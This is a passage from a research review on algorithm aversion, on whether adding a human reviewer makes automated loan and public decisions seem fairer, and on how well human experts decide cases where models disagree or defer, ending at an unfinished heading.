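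Zehnle and colleagues also found that resistance has weakened over time, especially in people's judgements of how competent AI is, and was close to zero in the most recent years. More realistic studies found smaller effects. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) also reports a small and shrinking reluctance, based on 287 results from more than 119,000 people. The three meta-analyses probably share many of the same experiments, so they aren't independent confirmations.

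### The same loan prediction from a model or an analyst

Most of these experiments concern forecasts or products, but Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) studied loans in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*. They showed 179 Americans ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of how likely the person was to repay. Some participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and others read that a statistical model had. After judging each prediction, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid.

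The analyst and the model made identical predictions, and both were badly wrong about four applicants who repaid. These four were two women and two men for some participants, and all women for the rest.

Participants rated the model as less fair than the analyst (*d* = −0.33), harder to understand (−0.41) and less suitable for use by their own bank (−0.53). The difference in understanding is odd, because nobody was told how either one worked. Among people whose written comments the researchers could classify, 25% of those who saw the analyst offered praise, compared with 6% of those who saw the model. Two people described the analyst as fair after seeing all the errors fall on women.

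As in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, seeing errors changed participants' ratings. They rated the model and the analyst about equally until they saw the first mistake. That mistake lowered the model's ratings more than the analyst's when all the mistakes affected women. When the mistakes affected both sexes, the two drops did not differ significantly, although with only about 45 people in each group the study could have missed a modest difference.

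The outcomes were identical, so outcome fairness can't explain the lower ratings. Participants may have thought it less fair for a machine to decide, which would be a matter of procedural fairness. They may also have thought that an analyst might learn from a mistake, while a model might repeat it with every similar applicant.

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, surveyed about 9,000 Americans on bank loans and pretrial release. Respondents chose one decision-maker from each pair after being told whether each was a human or an algorithm and how well it performed. For loans, the performance figures were the default rate and the error rates for white and minority applicants.

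When a human and an algorithm performed equally well, people on average preferred the human. Respondents fell into two groups of roughly equal size. One group believed that humans do better in the real world and preferred them, while the other believed that algorithms do better and preferred those, though slightly less strongly. Respondents in this study didn't hold algorithms to a higher standard. For example, a worse default rate reduced their preference for a human about as much as their preference for an algorithm.

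This seems to conflict with Mok and colleagues' results, but their participants watched a model misjudge named individuals, while Bansak and Paulson's read error rates. People may find it easier to judge a human and a machine by the same standard when their mistakes are presented as percentages.

### Four explanations

*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) attributes the preference for humans to a belief that machines overlook what is unique about each person. The researchers offered students a free test of their stress levels. They told some that a doctor would make the diagnosis and others that a computer would, and said that both were equally accurate. About 40% of those offered the doctor signed up, compared with just over a quarter of those offered the computer. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as unusual.

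Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed data from the same paper and found that people preferred the human provider to the AI only when both had equally good records. When people knew that the AI performed better, they clearly preferred it. Some of the worry about being unique may therefore be a worry about a wrong diagnosis, which a good record can relieve.

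Another explanation is that people think algorithms are unsuited to subjective tasks. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust algorithms less for such tasks. Mok and colleagues give planning weddings and detecting humour as examples. When Castelo and colleagues described a task as more objective, people became more willing to rely on an algorithm for it. People would presumably be more willing to let an algorithm make a lending decision if the bank described it as a calculation of risk rather than a judgement of character.

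Subjectivity is not the same as emotion. Qin and colleagues had 13 people rate how much logic and emotion each of the 93 kinds of decision involved. Sorting the decisions by these ratings didn't identify where people prefer AI, even when the ratings were combined with capability or the need for personal treatment.

People may also prefer a human decision-maker when the decision is a moral one. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, ran nine studies of driving, legal, medical and military decisions. Participants objected to machines making these decisions, partly because they thought a machine can't fully think or feel. In two of the studies, they objected even when they learned that the decision had turned out well, so greater accuracy can't fully answer the objection.

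Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair*, studied the sense of being reduced to numbers by comparing reactions to the same personnel decision when an algorithm made it and when a person did. In four laboratory experiments and an experiment with 1,654 people at an organisation, participants considered the algorithm's decision less fair. They assumed that the algorithm had left out qualities and circumstances that are hard to measure.

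That assumption is about both dignity and evidence. An applicant who expects a loan officer to notice such things will be disappointed if the officer sees only the form the model used, though she might still value having a person decide.

### Ratings and real choices

Confidence ratings can understate how reluctant people are to use an algorithm. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had seen the model's results were about as confident in it as in the human, but most still bet on the human.

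The pooled evidence is less clear. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) reports that Qin and colleagues found more favourable responses to AI in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour. Zehnle and colleagues' finding about realism seems to point the other way, since a real choice is presumably more realistic than a rating. But a study of behaviour can still be unrealistic. For example, participants may bet on a forecast in a laboratory, although few people do anything similar in ordinary life.

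The stakes in these experiments were also small. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first experiment, people would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on themselves. Someone might give up 40 cents to trust her own judgement but choose differently if a mortgage depended on it. The students who turned down the computer's stress test made a more personal choice, but they lost only a free test.

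Some businesses avoid algorithms even though they have more to lose. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. The firms that did made fewer forecasting errors. This doesn't prove that the other firms were averse to algorithms, since they may have lacked the data or staff to use them.

These choices differ somewhat from the one that matters to the bank's applicant. A forecaster who bets on a model is choosing a tool, and her bonus depends only on accuracy. Someone who is the subject of a decision, like the applicant, also has to live with how she was treated, so she may reasonably want reasons and a chance to be heard.

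### What the public thinks in medicine, courts, hiring and benefits

No poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked the same people whether a human or an algorithm should decide in all four of these areas. The broadest recent source is *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 publications from 2011 to 2025, most of them surveys. The review found more support for AI where people think it adds to human ability, and more scepticism where it seems to replace human judgement or threaten people's rights.

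In medicine, the findings differ according to whether the AI helps a doctor or is offered as an alternative to one. Biały and colleagues cite diagnosis as a use of AI that people support, but they are referring to AI that helps a doctor. MIT's account cites it as a use that people resist when the choice is between AI and a doctor. Asking people only whether they approve of "AI in diagnosis" can't distinguish the two.

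For courts, the most informative source is Bansak and Paulson's survey, which found the public divided over whether humans or algorithms would do better. For hiring, MIT's account reports resistance to AI in job interviews, in line with Newman and colleagues' experiments on personnel decisions. There is less evidence on benefits claims. Only 21 of the 251 publications concern public administration of any kind, and 99 cover attitudes to AI in general, which reveal little about who people think should decide a particular claim.

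People's stated preferences may also reflect how much they trust the institution. Biały and colleagues suggest that trust in a diagnostic AI may come partly from trust in the health system that uses it. By the same reasoning, a claimant who distrusts the benefits office may distrust both its software and its staff, and so see little advantage in a human decision.

### What to expect in disputed cases

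Dietvorst and colleagues' results suggest that an applicant who learns that two models disagree about her would lose confidence in both, since one must be wrong. Yet Meyer and colleagues' participants hardly changed their fairness ratings when they heard about a second model. One likely reason is that they didn't see anyone suffer from a mistake. If so, the bank should expect a stronger reaction when an applicant can point to an actual error, such as a loan refused to someone who then repaid another lender.

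Qin and colleagues' two conditions suggest that people will want a human for disputed cases even in fields where they usually accept AI. The bank's model is no more accurate than a coin toss on these cases, so anyone who understands this has little reason to consider it more capable than a loan officer. Meyer and colleagues' survey fits this prediction, since most participants suggested a human for removing fake reviews, a task that requires little personal treatment. The prediction is an extrapolation, because Qin and colleagues compared different kinds of task, not easy and hard cases within one task.

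People also tend to think humans are better than models at detecting exceptions, at least when the subject is a person. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare humans with the model on a scale where 3 meant equally good and 5 meant the human was much better. When the task concerned business students, humans scored 3.55 and 3.91 in two experiments on detecting exceptions, and 3.60 and 3.48 on treating each student individually. When it concerned airline traffic, they scored about 3 on both. An applicant on whom the models disagree looks like an exception, so people will probably expect the officer to notice something the models missed.

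The evidence on difficulty is mixed. Dietvorst and colleagues made their task easier for some participants by paying for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth. Those participants became more confident in themselves and less willing to use the model. This suggests that hard cases should make algorithms more attractive. But the result concerns people's confidence in their own forecasts, and an applicant can doubt her ability to predict defaults while trusting an expert's.

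Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes contrary research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, who suggest that in uncertain situations people accept a greater risk of a very bad forecast for a better chance of a very good one. Suppose a model's forecasts are always 10 points off, while a person's are exactly right half the time and 25 points off otherwise. People might choose the person despite her larger average error of 12.5 points, because only her forecasts are ever exactly right.

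A yes-or-no decision about a loan is either right or wrong, so whoever is right most often also has the best chance of giving a perfect answer. Applicants can't improve that chance by choosing a less accurate decision-maker. They may still prefer a loan officer to a more accurate algorithm, out of habit or because they hope she will find a decisive fact.

Pezzo and Beckstead's analysis and Bansak and Paulson's survey suggest that many people would choose an algorithm if they believed it was more accurate than a person. So support for the officer would probably fall if the bank disclosed that she was right about only half of the disputed applicants. Some support might remain, because some people object to a machine making the decision however well it performs. If people judge the officer's mistakes as leniently as Mok and colleagues' participants judged the analyst's, the bank will also lose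 less trust when she misjudges an applicant than when a model does.

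## Does adding a human make an automated decision seem fairer?

When a bank refers disputed cases to a loan officer, the models decide 880 of every 1,000 applications and the officer decides the other 120. In some experiments on mixed procedures like this, adding a person makes the procedure seem much fairer, and in others it makes no difference. The effect seems to depend a lot on what the person does.

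Theories of procedural justice help explain why. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal held that people consider a procedure fair if it treats everyone consistently, suppresses bias, uses accurate information, allows mistakes to be corrected and meets ethical standards. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker stressed whether the people affected can put their case and influence the result. Tom Tyler's later work also emphasises how people are treated, such as whether officials show them respect.

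A loan officer's review may do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. For example, it may correct an error in an applicant's file but lead the bank to treat similar applicants less consistently.

### How much of the work the human does

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 Americans to rate procedures for three public decisions: whether the police should search everyone in a small area for weapons, which students a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about all three decisions, with the same division of labour between human and machine in each. Some read that a human analysed the material and decided alone, while others read that an algorithm decided and nobody could override it.

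There were also two mixed versions, in which the algorithm assessed the case and a human had the final say. In one, the human always did a separate analysis. In the other, the human usually relied on the algorithm and did a separate analysis only in some cases. The table shows the average ratings, from 1 (very unfair, or not accurate at all) to 7 (very fair, or extremely accurate).

| Procedure | Fairness, all three | Police searches | School admissions | Refugee placement | Perceived accuracy |
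|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| Algorithm, and human analysis of every case | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Algorithm, and human analysis of some cases | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.83 |

People rated the algorithm with a full human analysis as the fairest procedure, ahead even of the human alone. It scored 0.56 points higher than the algorithm alone, or about 0.36 standard deviations, using the standard deviation of 1.55 that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assume in a sensitivity analysis. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a randomly chosen rating of this procedure would be higher than one of the algorithm alone about 60% of the time.

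The version in which a human analyses only some cases is closest to deferral. People rated it 0.20 points higher than the algorithm alone, or about 0.13 standard deviations. The difference is statistically significant across the three decisions together, but not for police searches or refugee placement separately. The same version scored only 0.05 points below the human alone, which is not significant, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach conclude that people will accept a good deal of delegation. For school admissions, however, people rated the human board significantly higher than this version.

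All of these averages are above the midpoint of the scale, so even the algorithm alone seemed acceptable to most people. The sample may have raised its rating, though, because about 63% of participants were men and more than three quarters had at least a four-year degree, and both groups tended to give higher ratings.

Perceived accuracy explains some of the differences in fairness ratings. People expected the algorithm with a full human analysis to be the most accurate procedure, and its fairness advantage over the human alone shrank once Hermstrüwer and Langenbach accounted for this. But the low fairness rating of the algorithm alone hardly changed. People thought it was less fair than the human even though they considered it about as accurate.

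### Checking a decision and making one

The human's role is closer still to the bank's referral rule in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023). The 267 participants read about Kim, whose online loan application a bank had refused. Some read that the process was fully automated, and others that a bank employee oversees the decision when the algorithm's confidence is low. The researchers also varied whether Kim got an explanation, whether Kim could appeal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

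The employee made no difference to ratings of procedural fairness, which the researchers measured by averaging answers to seven questions based on the criteria of Leventhal and of Thibaut and Walker. The data were about seven times as likely if oversight has no effect as if it has one. Whether the loan was for a house or a holiday also made no difference. In Meyer and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants wanted a human more often when the stakes were high.

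This null result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because the sample was too small. About 133 people rated each version of the process. It would take over 900 per version to reliably detect an effect of 0.13 standard deviations, the size that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found for human analysis of some cases. The two results are therefore compatible, and an occasional human check may help a little, but probably not much.

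Earlier studies had similar results. Yurrita and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others in which having a human supervise every algorithmic decision produced no detectable gain in perceived fairness. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe a study of bail by Simmons, in which 600 people rated a judge's decisions as equally fair with or without help from a computer program. Naomi Aoki's online experiment, listed in the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news*, may be more encouraging. Its title stresses that assuring people that humans remain in the loop is important for public trust in AI, but people can trust a system to work without thinking it fair.

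The clearest benefit appears in a study in which the human makes the decision. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) examined how a city might detect illegal holiday rentals. They first interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes. Many liked the idea of using AI to sift through reports but wanted a civil servant to catch its mistakes. One pointed out that a database might contain an out-of-date licence.

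The researchers then showed each of 223 people one of several versions of the system. In some, the AI alone decided whether to send the owner a warning letter. In others, the AI flagged suspicious properties, and a civil servant looked at its output and decided whether to send the letter. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, its benevolence (whether it means well towards the owner) and its integrity (whether it follows acceptable principles).

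All three ratings were higher with the civil servant. Whether a decision was human or automated accounted for about 32% of the variation in perceived ability, 24% in integrity and 18% in benevolence. Average benevolence rose from −1.68 to −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, or by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. Fairness ratings were 1.25 points higher on a seven-point scale. Neither the kind of model nor the source of its data had a significant effect on perceived integrity on its own.

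Ability and integrity predicted how fair people thought the process was, but benevolence did not once the analysis included the other two. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the civil servant made the process seem fairer because people saw the decision-maker as more able and more principled. That is plausible, but the estimated contributions of ability (1.40 points) and integrity (1.23) add up to more than twice the total effect of 1.25, so they must overlap heavily. All the ratings also came from one questionnaire, so people who already thought the process was fair may have rated everything about it more highly.

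Yurrita and colleagues point to the human's role to explain why adding a human helped in the rental study but not in the loan study. The civil servant makes the final decision with advice from the AI, whereas the bank employee supervises an AI that decides. I expect this difference to matter, but the studies also differ in subject, questions and severity, since a warning letter is milder than a refused mortgage. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. In their study, the human had the final say in both mixed versions, and the version with a full human analysis did better. The power to decide seems to be worth less if the person rarely looks at the case.

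People's preferences can also depend on whether they compare the options directly. Yurrita and colleagues report that in a study by Nagtegaal, people preferred a human working with an algorithm to a human alone on complex tasks only when they saw the two side by side. Meyer and colleagues' participants also compared their options directly, which may be one reason they chose the human so often. Each participant in the loan study saw only one version of the bank's process, much as the bank's applicants would. A procedure that people strongly prefer in a survey may therefore do little to change how fair applicants think their own decisions were.

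### Why the same person can help and hurt

In the loan study, people rated the process as slightly less consistent and slightly less free of bias when an employee oversaw low-confidence decisions. The average over all seven questions hardly changed, so small gains on the other five must have offset these losses, though none of the gains was statistically significant. Yurrita and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis of individual questions, so the losses need confirming too.

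These results make sense under Leventhal's criteria. An algorithm applies the same rule to everyone, while an employee who steps in only for some applicants may treat those applicants differently from the rest. In their written comments, 44 of the 267 participants discussed the pros and cons of a standard process that treats everyone equally, and 39 thought an algorithm would help to remove human bias. But 75 wanted more human involvement than the process had, whether or not it already included an employee. Some wanted a person to double-check borderline cases, which is close to what the bank's referral rule does.

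Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people may think of a decision-maker as either human or not, and so still see a process in which the AI decides first as a machine's decision. This would explain why people asked for a human even when the process included one. It also suggests that when an officer has decided a disputed applicant's case, the bank should tell her so, rather than say that its system has "human oversight".

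Whether a human makes the procedure seem fairer also depends on who the human is. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, a police officer deciding alone was rated about as fair as the algorithm alone (4.51 and 4.50), while human officials in the other two settings were rated fairer than the algorithm. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suspect that distrust of the police lowered the officer's score. They also note that a board makes the school decision, which may seem fairer than a decision by one person.

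Wang and Dietvorst, in *Neither Biased Algorithms nor Biased Humans are Desirable*, tested the effect of bias directly, although they asked about adding an algorithm to a human's decision rather than a human to an algorithm's. Across three experiments with 2,411 people, they described the human, the algorithm, both or neither as biased. In two experiments, participants rated whether a doctor or a judge should consult the algorithm, from 1 (strongly in favour) to 6 (strongly against). In the third, they chose whether a person grading essays for a prize should consult one.

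| Described as biased | Doctor (1–6) | Judge (1–6) | Chose to have the grader consult AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.91 | 4.10 | 55% |
| Human only | 2.36 | 2.69 | 73% |
| Algorithm only | 3.93 | 4.83 | 44% |
| Both | 3.16 | 3.28 | 49% |

On average, people opposed an unbiased judge consulting an algorithm but leaned towards a biased judge doing so, even when the algorithm was also biased. In all three experiments, they were still less supportive of consulting the algorithm when it was biased. By the same logic, an applicant who suspects loan officers of prejudice may think that referring the decision to one makes it less fair.

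None of these experiments varied only the human's expertise, so they can't show how much fairer an experienced loan officer would seem than a junior clerk. They don't isolate the effect of discretion either. When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach removed the human's power to override the algorithm, they also removed the human's occasional analysis, so the 0.20-point difference reflects both changes.

### Being heard, getting an explanation and appealing

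Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) explain in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people value a chance to speak even when it has little influence on the result, because being listened to acknowledges them as members of the community. They have to feel that someone has heard them, so a sham hearing doesn't have this effect. An explanation can reassure them that the decision-maker considered their arguments without bias, and it is usually the losing side that asks for one.

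Chen and colleagues tested whether a machine can provide any of this, using a sample of 1,710 people chosen to resemble the American population. Each read about a man named John who was seeking a refund for a camera, bail before a drug trial, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. Either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent, made the decision, and John always lost.

Some participants read that John had a hearing. If the decision-maker was an algorithm, he spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words so that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. The researchers also varied whether the decision was interpretable, meaning that John or anyone else could follow a flowchart to see how much each factor mattered. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average effects on perceived procedural fairness were as follows:

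| Change to the procedure | Effect on fairness rating |
|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 |
| The decision is interpretable | +0.31 |

These effects didn't differ significantly between the refund, bail and sentencing cases. Hearings raised the ratings of both human and algorithmic judges. If the effects are additive, an algorithm that holds a hearing and gives an interpretable decision would score about 0.14 points higher than a human who does neither, which is within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". The human would still score higher if both followed the same procedure.

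In an exploratory analysis by Chen and colleagues, beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness accounted for more of the human's advantage than beliefs about whether the judge understood John or gave him a voice. This fits the rental study, where ability but not benevolence predicted fairness. It seems to conflict with Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's finding that accuracy couldn't explain the low rating of an algorithm deciding alone. However, they asked about the accuracy of the estimate behind the decision, such as a student's chance of graduating. People may trust a machine's estimate and still doubt that it has considered everything relevant to the decision.

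The loan study tested explanations and appeals as well as human oversight. Kim learned from the explanation how much each piece of information counted and what would have led to approval. The explanation had a large effect on informational fairness (whether Kim received adequate information), accounting for 22% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. It also made the process seem more consistent, perhaps because participants could see that the bank applied the same criteria to everyone.

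The right to appeal had the largest effect on procedural fairness, accounting for 14% of the remaining variation, while oversight accounted for practically none. Some participants read that Kim could object and submit new information to the same system. Others read that Kim could request a new decision, based on the same information, from a human who had played no part in the original one. The two kinds of appeal improved procedural fairness by about the same amount. Among the individual questions, answers differed between the two only on ethics, and Yurrita and colleagues think this may mean that people want a human to handle the review.

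Appeals did less to make people think Kim had a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, agreement that Kim had a voice rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 with the first kind and −0.65 with the second. Agreement that Kim could influence the outcome rose from −1.69 to −1.21 and −1.30, respectively. Even with an appeal, people tended to think Kim had little voice or influence. In their comments, 47 participants wanted a chance to discuss the decision with a human, which neither appeal clearly offered.

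The wider evidence on appeals is mixed. Yurrita and colleagues cite a study by Vaccaro and others in which none of the appeal designs made a decision seem fairer. A right to appeal may also be of limited use to someone who doesn't know what to argue. Yurrita reports that 21 people who rent out their homes wanted help understanding and contesting a decision, and clarity about who was responsible.

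### What carries over to disputed cases

Announcing that an officer decides whenever the models disagree would probably not make the bank's whole process seem much fairer to the public. The loan study and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study offer a rough guide. In both, a human looked at only some cases, and the gain in perceived fairness over full automation was small or undetectable.

The larger gains in the rental study apply, if anywhere, to the 120 applicants whose cases the officer decides. In that study, a civil servant approved every warning letter, so the AI could never penalise anyone on its own. But when both of the bank's models refuse an applicant, no human decides her case, and the rental study provides no evidence that she would find this fairer because an officer decides other people's cases.

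As a rough estimate, suppose applicants care only about how the bank handled their own cases, and rate them as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants would. The 120 disputed applicants would give 5.20, the score for an algorithm with a full human analysis, and the other 880 would give 4.64, the score for an algorithm alone. The average would be 4.71, only 0.07 points higher than with no human. In Chen and colleagues' study, making decisions interpretable raised their ratings by about 0.31 points, and the bank could do that for all 1,000 applicants. Comparing ratings across studies is imprecise, but the difference is large enough to suggest that explaining every decision would improve perceived fairness more than referring 12% of them to a human.

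It is less clear whether the officer should see the models' predictions, as she would under selective friction. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants preferred a human who saw the algorithm's assessment to one who didn't, largely because they expected greater accuracy. But they were rating ordinary cases, whereas on a disputed loan each model is no more accurate than a coin toss. Applicants who knew this might not care whether the officer saw the predictions.

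No participant in these experiments learned that two equally good models had disagreed. The loan study comes closest, but it involved one model's low confidence rather than disagreement between two. Hearing about a disagreement might make people more grateful for the officer, or make them doubt the models' other decisions. A disagreement would also give the bank a reason to send some applicants to a human and not others. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants were given no such reason. They read only that the human "sometimes" did a separate analysis. People might consider a clear rule more consistent than that, or they might object that everyone should get an officer.

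The participants were also rating procedures that affected someone else. The loan study was designed this way to keep people's feelings about their own results out of the ratings. An applicant will probably think well of referral if the officer approves the loan but may not if she refuses it, whatever the applicant would have said in a survey.

The findings on appeals are easier to apply here. In the loan study, a right to appeal improved ratings equally whether or not an employee was involved in the original decision. It should therefore also help the 880 applicants who never reach an officer, including any who were wrongly refused among the 40 that both models misjudged.

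## Do human experts decide the disputed cases better?

If two yes-or-no models are equally accurate, each is right in half of the cases where they disagree, so a human expert must be right in more than half of those cases to improve on them. An experienced loan officer should manage that with ordinary applicants, but whatever makes the disputed ones difficult for the models, such as a thin credit history, may make them difficult for her too.

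No published study appears to have measured how often experts are right about cases on which equally accurate models disagree, or whether experts disagree with one another about those cases. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which a single AI withholds some of its answers, and from records of professionals overruling an algorithm.

### Are these cases hard for people too?

The experiment most like the bank's problem used wildlife photographs. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online to judge whether each of 80 images from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI had deferred on all 80 because its scores fell in an uncertain range. The researchers chose the images so that the AI's own guess was right for exactly half, the same accuracy as model A on the bank's disputed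 applicants. Each person saw 20 images under each of four conditions.

| What people saw with the image | Images judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| A message that the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | About 56% |
| Both | About 59% |

People were more accurate than the AI, which was right 50% of the time, under every condition. At 61.9% accuracy, a loan officer would judge 74 of the 120 disputed applicants correctly, compared with 60 for model A. The counts of 74 and 60 are calculated from averages in the paper.

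The images were still very hard for people, although individual volunteers had matched the consensus label about 96% of the time on a much broader set of the same photographs. People also tended to fail where the AI failed. When they couldn't see its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than chance.

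These were members of the public, and professionals may do better. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), clinicians working without AI made the right treatment decision 76% of the time on questions that an AI mostly got right and 62% of the time on those it mostly got wrong. They did worse on the AI's hard cases, but were still right more often than not.

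Since model A is right on half of the disputed cases, averaging the two figures suggests that such clinicians would be right on about 69% of them. That is probably too high, because the 76% includes many easy questions on which any two decent models would agree.

### What clinicians do when an AI abstains

Most evaluations of deferral are simulations. Researchers take past decisions that experts made without AI and assume the experts would decide the same way after an AI deferred to them. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states.

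The clinicians read about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of these. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so the clinicians had three yes-or-no decisions to make for each patient. The researchers based 45 cases on real patients, and at least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the right diagnoses.

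Every clinician saw nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, while 134 had some predictions withheld and saw a message that the model was deferring. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which 28 of the 135 predictions to withhold, and the table covers only those 28. The AI's accuracy averaged 10% on them and 91% on the other 107.

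| On the 28 predictions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated, among those who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients left untreated, among those who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnoses that were correct | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Condition missed, among patients who had it | 39% | 44% | 46% |

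Clinicians clearly did worse when they saw wrong predictions. Withholding those predictions returned unnecessary treatment to its level without AI but did not reduce undertreatment, which stayed about 11 percentage points higher than without AI. Undertreatment may be the more dangerous mistake for these patients. The remaining gap in overall treatment accuracy (55% versus 62%) was not statistically significant.

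The results for diagnosis are more encouraging. Diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered main outcome, recovered almost completely. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The finding about undertreatment is therefore worth taking seriously, but it is not settled.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that when the AI gave no prediction for a condition, clinicians may have taken this to mean that the patient didn't have it, even though all of them had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. Clinicians may also have neglected that condition because the ones with a visible score came to mind more easily. Such neglect couldn't happen with a loan application, where there is only one question to decide, and this may help to explain why a message about deferral did no harm in the wildlife experiment.

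Clinicians who have used decision-support software before may benefit more from deferral. Their treatment accuracy went from 61% without AI to 52% with the wrong predictions and back to 61% with deferral. Among the other clinicians, it went from 64% to 52% and then only to 55%. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians. Length of training doesn't seem to explain the difference, since physicians recovered by only 2 points, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants recovered by 13.

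On the 107 predictions that were mostly right, clinicians were 81% accurate when they saw everything and 83% accurate in the deferral group, compared with 91% for the AI. Weighting the two sets by size gives a rough comparison across all 135 decisions.

| Who decides | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clinician without AI | 73% |
| AI alone | 74% |
| Clinician who sees every prediction | 75% |
| Clinician who sees all but the 28 withheld predictions | 77% |
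| AI decides the 107, clinician decides the 28 | 84% |

The last row shows deferral as the bank would practise it, with the machine deciding every case it doesn't refer. The experiment didn't test this arrangement, and the 84% depends on a referral rule that had access to the right answers. A rule based on disagreement would send the clinician a mixture of the AI's correct and incorrect predictions, so the gain would be much smaller. But the estimate suggests that deferral can work even when the human is right only 55% of the time, provided the machine would have done worse on the same cases.

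### Should the expert see the models' predictions?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. The clinicians' fall from 62% to 50% is one example. In the wildlife experiment, people who saw only the AI's prediction were right on 41.9% of the images the AI misclassified, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions.

Seeing the AI's predictions raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points on images the AI had classified correctly, but lowered it by 8.7 points on images it had got wrong. Bondi and colleagues explain that people mostly agreed with the AI's correct answers already, so those predictions could change fewer people's answers. The AI's mistakes were on images that people were unsure about, which made people easier to sway.

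This counts against selective friction, which shows people a prediction with a warning. The closest condition tested showed both the prediction and the message about deferral, and people did about three points worse with both than with the message alone. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) prefer friction to abstention on legal grounds but leave open whether it improves decisions.

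In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, the most detailed study of how experts use predictions, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) paid 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions moved their judgements towards its own but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

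Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes that partly offset each other. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about 30% as much weight as their own, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone examines the scan. A radiologist notices a shadow and raises the probability to 60%, and an AI that has detected the same shadow also reports 60%. If she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds of 1.5 by 1.5, gets 2.25 and concludes that the probability is 69%. But both estimates rest on the same shadow, so the probability should still be 60%. A loan officer could make the same mistake with models A and B, which learned from the same records and base their predictions on much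 of the same evidence as the file on her desk.

Predictions may also distract experts from the information that makes them worth consulting. In the radiology experiment, clinical history improved accuracy, reducing the average error by 4%. According to *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, radiologists who see AI predictions make less use of clinical history, particularly in the cases where it should help most. Some reduction is sensible because a good prediction leaves less for the history to add, but the drop was about 2.6 times as large as it would be under the paper's model of rational judgement.

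A recommendation can influence a decision more than the prediction behind it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, where models would presumably also tend to disagree. If the bank wants an officer's independent opinion on a disputed applicant, it would do better to ask for it before showing the officer either prediction.

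### When judges overrule an algorithm

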